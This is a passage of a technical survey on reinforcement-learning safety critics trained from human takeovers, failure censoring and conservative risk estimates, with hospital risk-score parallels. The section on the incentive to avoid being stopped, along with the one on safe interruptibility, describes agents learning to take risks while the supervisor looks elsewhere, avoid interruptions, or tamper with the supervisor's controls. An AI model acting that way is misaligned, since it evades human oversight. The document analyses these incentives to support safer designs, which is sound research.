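Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, went further and used takeovers as the only reward signal. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises this reward, so its critic already estimates the negative of the discounted number of future takeovers, and the program needs no separate takeover critic.

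One argument for penalizing takeovers is that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has shown that something went wrong, but a car that copied the driver would learn only to brake hard at the last moment. If the car is instead penalized for the takeover, it can learn to avoid the situation altogether.

This works only if the timing of takeovers depends on the agent's behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested that in simulation with two types of artificial supervisor. One compared the agent's action with its own, using a separate estimate of how good each was, and usually took over when the agent's was clearly worse. The other took over at random. The table shows the results with the least skilled supervisors, on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score. HG-DAgger is a method that imitates the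 supervisor's corrections.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With well-timed takeovers, RLIF far outperformed the supervisors it learned from. The random takeovers used the same unskilled supervisors, so the difference in results comes from the timing. However, scores with random takeovers varied widely between runs in walking and hopping. Luo and colleagues also let the artificial supervisors judge better than they could act. When the researchers made that judgement less accurate, the agents did worse.

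They also prove a bound that depends on this judgement. It concerns the shortfall, the amount by which a policy's total reward on the real task falls below the best possible:

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(shortfall of the judging policy, shortfall of the acting policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

The judging policy is the standard the supervisor uses to decide when to take over, and the acting policy is how the supervisor behaves once in control. The supervisor tolerates actions that are worse by up to δ, and ε measures how often a policy disagrees with these two policies. If δ and ε are both 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 1, while the total reward can reach 100. The theorem assumes that the supervisor would never take over from either policy, so it does not cover someone who takes the wheel out of nervousness.

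A person supplied the takeovers in two tests on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100 per cent success rate after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in all, and to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate after seven rounds.

### Newer uses of takeovers

Recent systems often treat a takeover as a comparison between two actions. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the person's action as preferred and the agent's proposed action as rejected. The agent also earns a reward of 1 for completing its task. Its critic estimates that reward, so nothing in the system predicts the next takeover.

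The policy learns to move towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, and a learned gate sets the strength of this correction in each state. Where a person has taken over, the gate's target rises with the critic's estimate of how much better the person's action is than the agent's current one. The target is 0.5 if the critic rates the two actions equally, and lower if it rates the agent's action higher. In states from runs without human intervention, training pushes the gate towards 0 so that the correction does not spread to them.

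One of the test tasks was to press a bell. The arm received a reward for any successful press, but the person took over when it approached from the side, where it might tip the bell over. Without the comparisons, the arm tended to keep approaching from the side. Mo and colleagues report that their method learned faster and required less human effort than earlier methods in three tasks on a real arm.

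They also describe two other recent systems, HIL-SERL, which adds the person's corrections to the experience the critic learns the task from, and SIL-RI, which trains an extra policy to imitate the corrections and keeps the agent close to that policy. All three systems make more use of what the person does in a correction than of how likely a correction is to be needed. The warning system of Feldman and colleagues (2025) is closer to a takeover critic because it learns from the moments when a person stops the robot.

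### The incentive to avoid being stopped

If takeovers reduce the agent's reward, it can improve its score by behaving better, or by behaving just as badly in ways that lead to fewer takeovers. Suppose a robot heads for a ledge in 20 runs out of 100 and the supervisor stops it in 18 of them. If it learns to head for the ledge in only 10 runs, and the supervisor is as alert as before, there will be 9 takeovers. If it still heads for the ledge in 20 runs, but mostly when the supervisor is looking elsewhere, there may also be 9. The penalty is the same, but the supervisor fails to stop 1 approach in the first case and 11 in the second.

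This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. A learning algorithm strengthens any behavior that is followed by fewer takeovers, and the label does not record why the supervisor did not take over.

Li, Peng and Zhou found related problems when they removed parts of HACO. With no penalty for takeovers, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. The person then took over and demonstrated good driving, which raised the value the car was trying to maximise. With a fixed penalty of 1 instead of the cosine, the car stayed at its starting point, where nobody had a reason to take over. Neither car completed a test drive. The researchers used human supervisors and had the budget to repeat only a few of the tests, so the results show that such behaviour can occur but not how often.

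LaND's robot controlled only its steering, so it could not have avoided disengagement by standing still. HIRL also penalises blocked actions. In Road Runner, where dying could earn extra points, one HIRL agent found a way to die that an early Blocker did not recognise. None of these agents could interfere with the supervisor's controls. A more capable agent with a wider choice of actions might be able to, and the same penalty would then give it an incentive to do so.

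### Agents designed to ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) has the opposite aim, which is to let a person interrupt an agent repeatedly without the agent learning to prevent or seek interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have accidentally changed the robot's task, because the designer still wanted the boxes brought in.

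Orseau and Armstrong call a policy safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't prevent it from eventually choosing the actions that would be best with no further interruptions. They prove that a policy that maximises its reward with interruptions included is not always safely interruptible, because it may avoid places where people interrupt it.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, is safely interruptible. It updates its estimate for each step using the value of the best action available at the next step, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes, so forced actions lower its estimates, and it must be modified to be safely interruptible. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To make that possible, interruptions must sometimes fail to take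 effect early in learning, though they become fully reliable in the long run. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

RLIF would still give the agent an incentive to avoid takeovers if it switched to Q-learning. The proof shows that the actions an interruption forces on the agent don't distort its estimates, but in RLIF the interruption also changes the reward. Because that reward measures only takeovers, an algorithm that correctly learns the best policy for it will learn to avoid them.

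### Why learn from takeovers anyway

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already given the agent the right reward, so the agent has little to learn from an interruption. In their example, a person carries a robot out of the rain because of the weather, which gives the robot no information about how well it handles boxes.

HACO, LaND and RLIF address the case in which the designer has no such reward. A person can more easily recognise that a car is about to leave the road than write down everything that good driving involves. If the agent ignored takeovers in this case, it would discard most of what it could learn about its task. It would also keep returning to the same danger, and the supervisor would have to take over each time.

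Whether an agent should learn from a takeover therefore depends largely on what caused it. A takeover prompted by the agent's behavior contains information the agent needs, but learning from one caused by rain, a shift change or a software update introduces a bias. A designer could ask supervisors to record the reason for each takeover and leave unrelated ones out of the training data, although Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs is also likely to introduce a bias.

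A designer could also hide the supervisor from the agent's sensors, so that the agent cannot save its risks for when nobody is watching. The agent could still learn which kinds of bad behaviour people tend to overlook. Using the critic only to block actions, with no penalty, weakens the incentive but does not remove it if the agent loses task reward when it is blocked.

Takeovers can become rarer because an agent is safer or only because it is harder to catch. To tell which, the designer has to remove the supervisor somewhere that failures do little harm and count the failures. Li, Peng and Zhou did this in their simulator, and both the car that headed for the edge of the road and the car that never moved failed every test drive. LaND's main result lacks this check. It measures the distance between disengagements, so a person's decision to disengage the robot supplied both the training label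 and the score.

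## How takeovers hide failures from the critic

When a takeover prevents a failure, that failure is missing from the data a failure critic learns from, a problem statisticians call censoring. A failure critic trained on supervised runs will therefore underestimate how dangerous the robot is without supervision. The designer cannot simply count every takeover as a missing failure, because sometimes the robot would not have failed without the takeover.

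### A supervisor at the ledge

This example uses the robot that goes forward half the time and otherwise turns away for good. It leaves out the discount, so every figure is a probability. A supervisor now watches the last position before the edge. When the robot is there, she takes over 90 per cent of the time, always in time, and the cases she misses are random.

From one step away, the robot falls only if she misses it and it then goes forward, and the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. From farther back, it must first reach that position, which it does half the time from two steps away and a quarter of the time from three.

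| Steps from the ledge | Risk with nobody watching | Observed falls | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.225 |

In every row, the observed fall rate is a tenth of the true risk, and the takeover rate is 1.8 times the true risk. In 800 runs from three steps away, the robot would fall about 100 times without takeovers. With takeovers, there are about 10 falls and about 180 takeovers. Half of those takeovers prevented a fall, and in the other half the robot would have turned away by itself.

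Both labels at least rank the three positions correctly, but that stops being true when the supervisor watches some places more closely than others. Suppose an unwatched wet patch elsewhere on the floor topples the robot one time in ten. The observed failure rate there is 0.1, twice the rate at the last position before the ledge, although that position is five times as dangerous. A takeover critic would give that position 0.9 and the wet patch 0.

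### The term that nobody observes

Consider all the runs that would end in failure if nobody helped. With a supervisor present, each of them goes one of two ways. Either she stays out and the failure occurs, or she takes over first and the data contain a takeover instead. Adding the two groups gives an identity:

risk without help = observed failures + takeovers × chance that each would have ended in failure

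At one step from the ledge this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5, and at two steps it is 0.025 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.25. A designer can count the failures and the takeovers, but can't observe the factor of 0.5 in each sum, because the takeover ends the run that would have revealed it.

Without that factor, the data only place the risk at one step between 0.05, if no takeover prevented a fall, and 0.95, if every takeover did. More runs would not narrow this range. A supervisor who takes over more often widens it, and one who takes over every time leaves a range from 0 to 1.

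The missing factor also depends on the supervisor. Suppose she takes over in 90 per cent of cases two steps from the edge and never at the last position. From two steps away, the robot still falls in 0.025 of the runs, but the takeover rate has doubled to 0.9. The chance that each takeover prevented a fall has halved to 0.25, because she now stops many runs in which the robot would have turned away later.

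The identity holds only if two conditions are met. First, observed failures must include only runs without a takeover, because a run in which the robot falls after a late takeover is already counted as a takeover. Second, the robot must behave before a takeover as it would with no supervisor present. An agent that has learned to take its risks while the supervisor looks away violates the second condition.

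### What the program writes down

When a takeover cuts a run short, the simplest outcome to record is "no failure". *Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses a similar rule to train an estimate of the chance of survival. The program picks a random number of steps to look ahead, and if the run ends before then without a failure, for example at a time limit, it labels the sample as survived. The estimate matches the true chance of survival only if nothing cuts runs short. Applying this rule to takeovers would be worse than applying it to time limits, which end runs regardless of danger, because it would label the robot safe when a person had taken over believing it was unsafe.

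Discarding every run with a takeover doesn't work either. From two steps away, 55 runs in 100 have no takeover, and on average 2.5 of these end in a fall. The estimated risk is therefore 4.5 per cent instead of the true 25 per cent, because the robot went towards the ledge in every discarded run.

Ausset, Clémençon and Portier (2019), in *Empirical Risk Minimization under Random Censorship*, show that dropping censored cases generally biases a prediction of how long something will last. They correct this by giving more weight to cases that were likely to be censored but were not. The correction assumes that, given the inputs, the timing of the censoring reveals nothing more about the outcome. This assumption would fail if a supervisor stopped the robot because she heard a loose wheel that its sensors missed. The runs she left alone would be safer than the ones she stopped, even with identical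 sensor readings.

Adding older data from before there was a supervisor reduces the error without removing it. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies a system that sets a level of supply and cannot see how far demand exceeds it. If a share ρ of the training data is censored in this way, the system learns towards

(1 − ρ) × true average + ρ × average of the cases it can still observe

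A failure critic trained on an equal mix of supervised and unsupervised runs would estimate the risk one step from the ledge as (0.5 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275. As supervised runs accumulate, the estimate falls towards 0.05.

### The same problem in hospitals

Hospital risk scores have had this problem for longer. A program usually learns such a score by finding which measurements came before a bad outcome in past patients. Dyagilev and Saria (2015) point out in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* that if doctors always treat a certain group of very ill patients in time, those patients never have the outcome, so the program associates their symptoms with low risk. A doctor who later relies on the score may leave similar patients untreated.

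The test used a simulated flu. Temperature tended to rise in half the patients, and white blood cell count in the other half. Each reading had ten levels, and a patient who reached the tenth died. Treatment at a severe level brought the patient back to a mild one. Logistic regression, a standard method, learned to predict death within ten time steps. Two other scores were trained on pairs of readings, each pair labeled with which reading was worse.

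The table shows how well each score separated patients who died from patients who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Treatment in the training data | Treatment in the test data | Logistic regression | Ranking score, linear | Ranking score, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.974 |
| Severe fever, probability 0.1 | None | 0.963 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
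| Severe fever, probability 0.3 | None | 0.769 | 0.973 | 0.981 |
| Severe fever, probability 0.3 | High cell count, probability 0.3 | 0.510 | 0.978 | 0.996 |

A little treatment in the training data did almost no harm. But in the last row, logistic regression was trained on patients whose fevers doctors often treated, and it did no better than guessing when doctors treated the other symptom instead. The ranking scores still performed well because a comparison between two sets of readings doesn't depend on what the doctor did next. However, the simulation gave them an advantage, because the rule for ordering pairs comes close to describing how the simulated disease works. A pair counted as ordered if one reading was at least two levels higher and the other no lower.

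Dyagilev and Saria then applied the method to sepsis, a whole-body reaction to infection, using the records of 16,234 adults in intensive care at one medical centre. They didn't ask doctors to compare patients. A clinical guideline sorts patients into four stages, from no sepsis to septic shock, and the program drew 12,000 training pairs from different stages. The score g was chosen to make the following sum small:

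average of max(0, 1 − [g(worse) − g(milder)]) + λ × average of (change in g / time between readings)²

The first part penalises pairs that are in the wrong order or too close together. The second penalises sudden jumps, because sepsis develops slowly. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts.

On patients held back from training, the tree-based score ordered up to 94.6 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 68 per cent for APACHE II and 63 per cent for SOFA, two widely used intensive care scores. Dyagilev and Saria expected that gap, since they had trained their score on exactly this task. The score's changes over time are more informative. It rose in about three quarters of 587 patients during the last hours before septic shock, and its trend improved after patients received fluids in at least three quarters of 81 cases.

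The tree-based score reached 0.878 for predicting shock within 48 hours, on the same scale as in the table, against 0.864 for a predictor that learned directly from the outcome. The margins of error overlap. The direct predictor also had some protection against censoring, because its training data left out patients who received fluids and then had no shock.

All the sepsis patients came from one medical centre, and the tests did not compare different treatment habits. The evidence that rankings hold up when those habits change therefore comes only from the simulation, and Dyagilev and Saria say the question needs further work.

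The idea could also apply to robots. A person could mark which of two moments looks more dangerous, whether or not anyone took over. But a ranking doesn't give a probability to compare with a risk threshold, and a designer who set the threshold from observed failures would reintroduce the censoring.

### Rescue inside Recovery RL

This problem can arise even when no human supervises the robot. In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on runs that include rescues by the recovery policy, so the critic's estimates depend on how well those rescues work.

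Suppose the recovery policy saves the robot nine times out of ten when the gate stops it at the last position. Going forward from two steps away then has a value of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, compared with 0.5 without rescue. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 therefore allows the move.

If the floor becomes slippery and the recovery policy saves the robot only half the time, the correct value rises to 0.25, which is above the threshold. But the critic's estimate stays near 0.05 until enough new falls enter its data.

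The offline data do contain failures, because nothing rescued the robot in those runs. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested what each source of data contributes in the Object Extraction task. Performance fell sharply when they skipped the offline training, and much less when they kept it but stopped updating the critic and recovery policy during the task. So updating on rescued behaviour helped on balance, but the failures without rescue mattered more. The test changed the critic and the recovery policy together, so it does not show how much either one gained.

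Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) compared critics more directly in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses the same kind of gate but divides the learning into stages. The robot first moves at random, and a critic learns the risk of that behaviour with the usual recursion. A recovery policy then learns to keep this critic's values low. The task policy starts learning only after that, with the gate and the recovery policy in place. The critic thus estimates the risk to a robot that keeps moving at random and that nobody rescues.

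As an alternative, they trained a recovery policy directly to avoid failures and used that policy's critic for the gate. This critic estimates the risk if the recovery policy acts from now on. They also tried a hand-made measure, the distance to the nearest obstacle, which the robot would not normally know.

In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a target among pillars. It earned more reward and had fewer failures with the random policy's critic than with the distance measure, and it did worse still on both counts with the recovery policy's critic.

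Censoring is one possible explanation. A good recovery policy escapes from most places near an obstacle, so its critic gives those places low risk values and the gate triggers too late. Maps of the critics' values are consistent with this. Values from the random policy's critic fell evenly with distance from an obstacle in every direction, but values from the recovery policy's critic did not.

However, a policy that avoids obstacles also supplies few examples of collisions, so its critic may simply have been inaccurate. Wang and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They also do not report adjusting the threshold for each critic, which would matter if one critic's values were much lower than another's. The comparison comes from a single environment, and they present it only as curves. It is therefore only a weak reason to train a gate's critic on behaviour without rescue.

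In medicine, *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* similarly recommends that a model that doctors will use to decide whom to treat should ideally be developed on patients who have had no treatment. Such patients are hard to find, whereas a robot's designer can simulate runs in which nobody takes over. Random movement is still only a stand-in for the task policy, because a robot following that policy will face different dangers.

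### Risk with rescue or without it

*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four meanings of "the risk" of a bad outcome when help may arrive later, and estimates each for 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients. For these patients, the bad outcome is death and the help is a kidney transplant. The table gives the paper's ten-year figures for a patient aged 50, next to the figures for the human-supervised robot one step from the ledge.

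| Meaning of the risk | Dialysis patient | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, with help available as usual | 43% | 5% |
| Bad outcome before any help arrives | 34% | 5% |
| Bad outcome or help, whichever comes first | 95% | 95% |
| Bad outcome if help never came | 59–62% | 50% |

The first two figures are the same for the robot because its supervisor's rescues always work, but they differ for patients because some die after a transplant. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the first three meanings carry over to new patients only if doctors keep treating people as they did in the data. The last does not depend on how doctors treat people, but estimating it requires assumptions that the data cannot confirm. One is that the researchers have measured everything that affected both the decision to treat and the patient's chances.

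Risk with rescue is the right quantity when the rescue arrangements will stay the same. An owner who wants to know how many robots will break next month, with the same supervisor on duty, needs the 5 per cent figure. Risk with rescue can also be right for a gate that will get another chance to act. Stopping the robot three steps from the ledge loses task reward, and waiting adds little risk if a rescue at the edge nearly always works. The choice in Recovery RL is reasonable in that case, but it leaves little margin if the critic is wrong or the recovery policy gets worse.

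A designer deciding whether help is needed at all has to know the risk without rescue. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, observe that doctors who start treatment because of a high score implicitly assume that the score shows the risk without treatment. A company that withdrew its supervisors because a failure critic's values were low would make the same assumption, and in the ledge example falls would then become ten times as common.

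Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think this criticism of ordinary risk scores goes too far. They reject the claim that prediction models with no causal basis are futile or even harmful, arguing that such a model is meant to give the probability of an outcome for a particular patient and need not show what an intervention would change. This is a fair defence of the owner's forecast for next month, but it does not help the company that wants to withdraw its supervisors, because withdrawing them changes the conditions on which the forecast was based.

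Intervening can also make things worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares language-model agents with and without interventions from a language-model critic. Suppose F tasks fail and S succeed without intervention, and that intervening saves a share r of the failures and spoils a share d of the successes. Intervention then reduces failures only if rF is greater than dS. With 10 failures and 90 successes, saving half the failures gains 5 tasks, but spoiling a tenth of the successes loses 9. For one model on one question-answering test, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3 to 46.1 per cent with intervention.

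A designer who checks a critic after deployment can easily confuse the two risks. Suppose a critic correctly estimates the unaided risk at the ledge as 50 per cent and calls a supervisor, who prevents nine falls in ten. Only 5 per cent of the runs now end in a fall, so the critic's estimate looks far too high. If the designer retrains the critic on the new runs, its estimate drops, it calls the supervisor less often, and the falls return. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same kind of loop in hospitals, where doctors' responses to a prediction distort later outcomes.

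*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. If a critic predicts the risk of failure without human help, a gap between predicted and observed failures may therefore mean that takeovers are preventing failures.

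## Which critic is more cautious, and where

A safety critic is conservative if it overestimates risk, meaning that its value for an action is higher than the true discounted probability of failure. Some overestimation is useful, because stopping an action too early usually does less harm than stopping it too late. But with every unnecessary block, the agent loses task reward and a chance to learn.

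Caution can come from the labels or from the designer's choices. If a supervisor takes over twice as often as the robot would have failed, a critic that predicts takeovers perfectly will overstate the risk of failure by a factor of two. A designer can also add caution to either kind of critic by lowering the risk threshold, raising the risk discount or training the critic to overestimate risk.

Lowering the threshold makes any critic block more actions, so one can infer little about the labels from the number of alarms. But the threshold doesn't change how the critic ranks actions. If a critic rates a dangerous action at 0.05 and a harmless one at 0.3, every threshold low enough to block the dangerous action also blocks the harmless one.

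### Discount, threshold and a second critic

The discount and the threshold together determine how early a gate acts. The table gives a failure critic's value for "forward" in the ledge example, where the robot goes forward half the time after that action.

| Steps from the ledge | No discount | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.128 | 0.031 |

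With a threshold of 0.15, the gate raises the alarm two steps from the ledge if the discount is 0.8, but only at the last position if it is 0.5. With a discount of 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.1 moves the alarm back to two steps from the ledge. A threshold therefore means little unless the designer also states the discount. With SQRL's default settings, the gate would also raise the alarm two steps from the ledge.

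Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both settings for Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other methods that had a safety critic. They also mapped the critic's values in their navigation tasks. With a higher discount factor, the values rose more gradually towards an obstacle, which gives an earlier warning. When the factor was too high, large values spread so widely that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart. This may be partly because the robot always headed for the nearest obstacle in the offline data. A collision is then certain from almost anywhere, so with a discount factor of 1 the correct value is close to 1 everywhere.

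The exact threshold mattered less. In the Object Extraction task, Recovery RL had relatively few failures across a range of thresholds with the discount held fixed. The methods that trained a single policy with a risk penalty were more sensitive to the size of that penalty.

Recovery RL uses the higher of two critics' risk estimates, which adds further caution. If the critics' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the higher estimate will be too high by about 0.056 on average. Taking the higher estimate changes nothing where the two match, so it adds caution mainly for actions with little training data. But both critics learn from the same data, so if those data contain no falls on a wet floor, both may rate the wet floor as safe.

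### An upward bias built into training

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a failure critic to overestimate risk on purpose. They adapted a method for learning from fixed logs that keeps an agent from being too hopeful about the reward for untried actions. By reversing the sign of one term, they made the critic more pessimistic about risk. The critic learns by minimising this sum:

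α × (average Q of stored actions − average Q of the current policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The first part pushes the critic's values up for actions that the policy would take now and down for actions in the stored data. The weight α sets how hard it pushes. The second part is the usual squared gap between the two sides of the recursion.

Suppose that, in some state, "left" has a target of 0.3 and "right" has a target of 0.2. "Left" makes up 20 per cent of the stored actions there, but the policy has since changed and now picks it 40 per cent of the time. If the critic can set each value freely, the sum is smallest when

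Q = target + α × (policy's probability ÷ share in the data − 1)

With α at 0.1, "left" rises to 0.4 and "right" falls to 0.175. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the estimate is 0.265 instead of 0.24. The bias is therefore largest for actions that the policy has recently started to favour, which have little data. For an action the policy is moving away from, the estimate can be too low.

When the agent acts, the program filters candidate actions much as SQRL does, with a limit of 100 draws. It also limits how far each update can change the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy after each update satisfies

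failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

Here χ is the failure probability per episode that the designer will accept, and ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of runs. Δ is how much the critic overstates, on average, the extra risk of the policy's actions compared with the old policy's. δ is the limit on how far an update can change the policy, and ε_C is the largest change in average risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

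The argument for conservatism is that Δ has a minus sign in the bound, so a larger overestimate of risk lowers the bound. With the experiments' discount of 0.99 and δ of 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times ε_C, and the researchers can guarantee only that ε_C is at most 2. In that worst case, Δ would have to exceed 28 to bring the bound below χ, but the program caps the critic's values at 1. At these settings, the bound is therefore useful only if ε_C is very small.

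The experiments give better support. In simulated tasks that included driving around traps, pushing a block and walking on four legs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50 per cent fewer failures than with earlier methods. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning.

Even with χ set to zero, the agents had "quite a few failures". The researchers attribute these mainly to the critic's errors early in training, and the failure rate fell quickly after about 500 episodes. An upward bias cannot make up for failures missing from the data, because a critic with no information about a danger has no basis for rating it riskier than anything else.

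If α is much too large, the bias is so strong that no action passes the threshold and the robot stops acting. To prevent this, the program stops sampling after 100 draws, which breaks the guarantee early in training. In practice, the researchers tried values of α from 0.05 to 5 and found almost no difference in performance.

### When caution stalls learning

An agent can stall long before every action fails the threshold. Many methods train the policy by following the critic's slope, which is how much the estimated risk changes with a small change in the action. Suppose two neighbouring actions have true risks of 0.2 and 0.6. If a biased critic rates them at 0.95 and 0.97, it still ranks them correctly, but the difference has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.02, so the policy has almost no slope to follow.

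Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative critics often cause this problem, by inflating or flattening the estimated costs. Their remedy is to concentrate the caution where the critic is uncertain and the estimated cost is high. For each stored sample, the program computes an uncertainty score u, which measures how much a small change to that sample would alter the critic's parameters. The score is high if few other samples affect the parameters in the same way. The strength of the conservative term for that sample is

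log(1 + u) × (2 if the estimated cost is above the batch average, otherwise 1)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme scores from dominating. After each update, the program also picks the most uncertain samples and moves their estimates towards those of nearby samples the critic is more confident about. This could make the estimates wrong at a sharp boundary such as a ledge, where a nearby sample may be completely safe.

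Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. Their critics estimate the total cost of an episode, which can include several violations, instead of the probability of a single failure. The table gives the average reward followed by the average cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal, fewer hazards | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
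| Drive to a goal, more hazards | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Drive to a button, fewer hazards | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Drive to a button, more hazards | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Reach with a robot arm | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| Run within a speed limit | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

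The uncertainty-weighted critic earned more reward than the conservative one in four tasks and had a lower cost in five, but many of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. Its average cost still exceeded the limit in four tasks.

Surprisingly, the conservative critic had a higher average cost than the ordinary critic in four of the six tasks, so overstating risk did not reliably make the agent safer.

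Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's estimates with a true map of the hazards in the second driving task. The error in the slope was 0.58 for the ordinary critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. Its estimates could therefore be better suited to a gate, which only has to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, than to a policy that follows the slope.

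In Recovery RL, the gate and the model-free recovery policy use the same critic, and the recovery policy learns by following the critic's slope. If a strong bias flattened the critic's estimates, the gate might still trigger in time, but the recovery policy would have trouble learning which actions are safer.

### People step in before the failure

A designer could add any of these settings to a takeover critic. Takeover critics are arguably more cautious to begin with, because supervisors step in before a failure, sometimes step in when no failure would have followed, and seldom miss a real danger.

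A takeover critic raises alarms earlier than a failure critic because its labels come earlier. Suppose a supervisor always takes over two steps from the ledge, and the discount is 0.8. Three steps from the ledge, a gate with a threshold of 0.15 would block "forward" if it used the takeover critic, which rates the action at 0.8, but allow it if it used the failure critic, which rates it at 0.128.

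However, this advantage depends on when people take over, and *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that their timing varies a great deal, even when the same person watches the same video. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot arms failing at 52 different tasks. They watched each video five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both operators, more than half the marks differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

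A shift of that size can change the values a critic learns. For a robot that acts ten times a second with a discount of 0.95, 3.3 seconds is 33 steps, and 0.95^33 is about 0.18. The same moment could get a value of 1 if the takeover happened at once, or 0.18 if it happened 3.3 seconds later. A critic trained on both cases would learn a value in between, which would be too low for a designer who wants the earliest warning.

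Every video in the video test ended in failure, so the test could not measure unnecessary takeovers. The operators were also only watching, and someone with a hand on the controls may react differently.

Zhang and colleagues' method, GAINS, learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, and the agent chooses by comparing only the worse part of each range. The agent receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and −1 for the step before a takeover. Suppose one action leads to a total of 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always leads to 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so an ordinary agent would pick the first action. An agent that compares only the worse half of the outcomes would pick the second, because 4 is better than −1.

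The designer can also adjust caution by choosing how much of the range of outcomes to include. In a simulated task where a robot pushes boxes to their targets, removing the cautious choice lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. But too much caution slowed learning here too. In a task where the robot lifts a cube, an agent that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes was 10 per cent less successful after 4,000 training steps than one that considered the worst 70 per cent.

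These results show that learning a range of outcomes can help, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare consistent with inconsistent supervisors, so it is unclear whether it helps because takeover times vary. GAINS also combines task success and takeovers in one estimate, so its values don't measure danger alone.

### People also step in when nothing would go wrong

Even a low rate of unnecessary takeovers can swamp the necessary ones, because most moments are safe. Suppose a robot is in danger in 0.5 per cent of moments, meaning that it will fail unless someone takes over. Its supervisor takes over in 95 per cent of the dangerous moments and 2 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 moments, that gives:

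| | Moments | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 500 | 475 |
| Safe | 99,500 | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,465 |

Only 475 of the 2,465 takeovers (about 19 per cent) were necessary. Takeovers are almost five times as frequent as dangerous moments, so a critic that predicts takeovers correctly will overstate danger by the same factor on average. If the supervisor took over in only 0.2 per cent of the safe moments, about 70 per cent of takeovers would be necessary.

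A gate would not necessarily block five times too often, because that depends on how the unnecessary takeovers are distributed. If they are scattered at random, the critic learns a value of 0.02 for safe moments and 0.95 for dangerous ones, and a threshold of 0.2 separates them perfectly. But suppose all 1,990 cluster in a narrow corridor that makes the supervisor nervous, where the robot spends 3,980 safe moments. The critic then gives the corridor a value of 0.5, and the same gate blocks the robot there every time.

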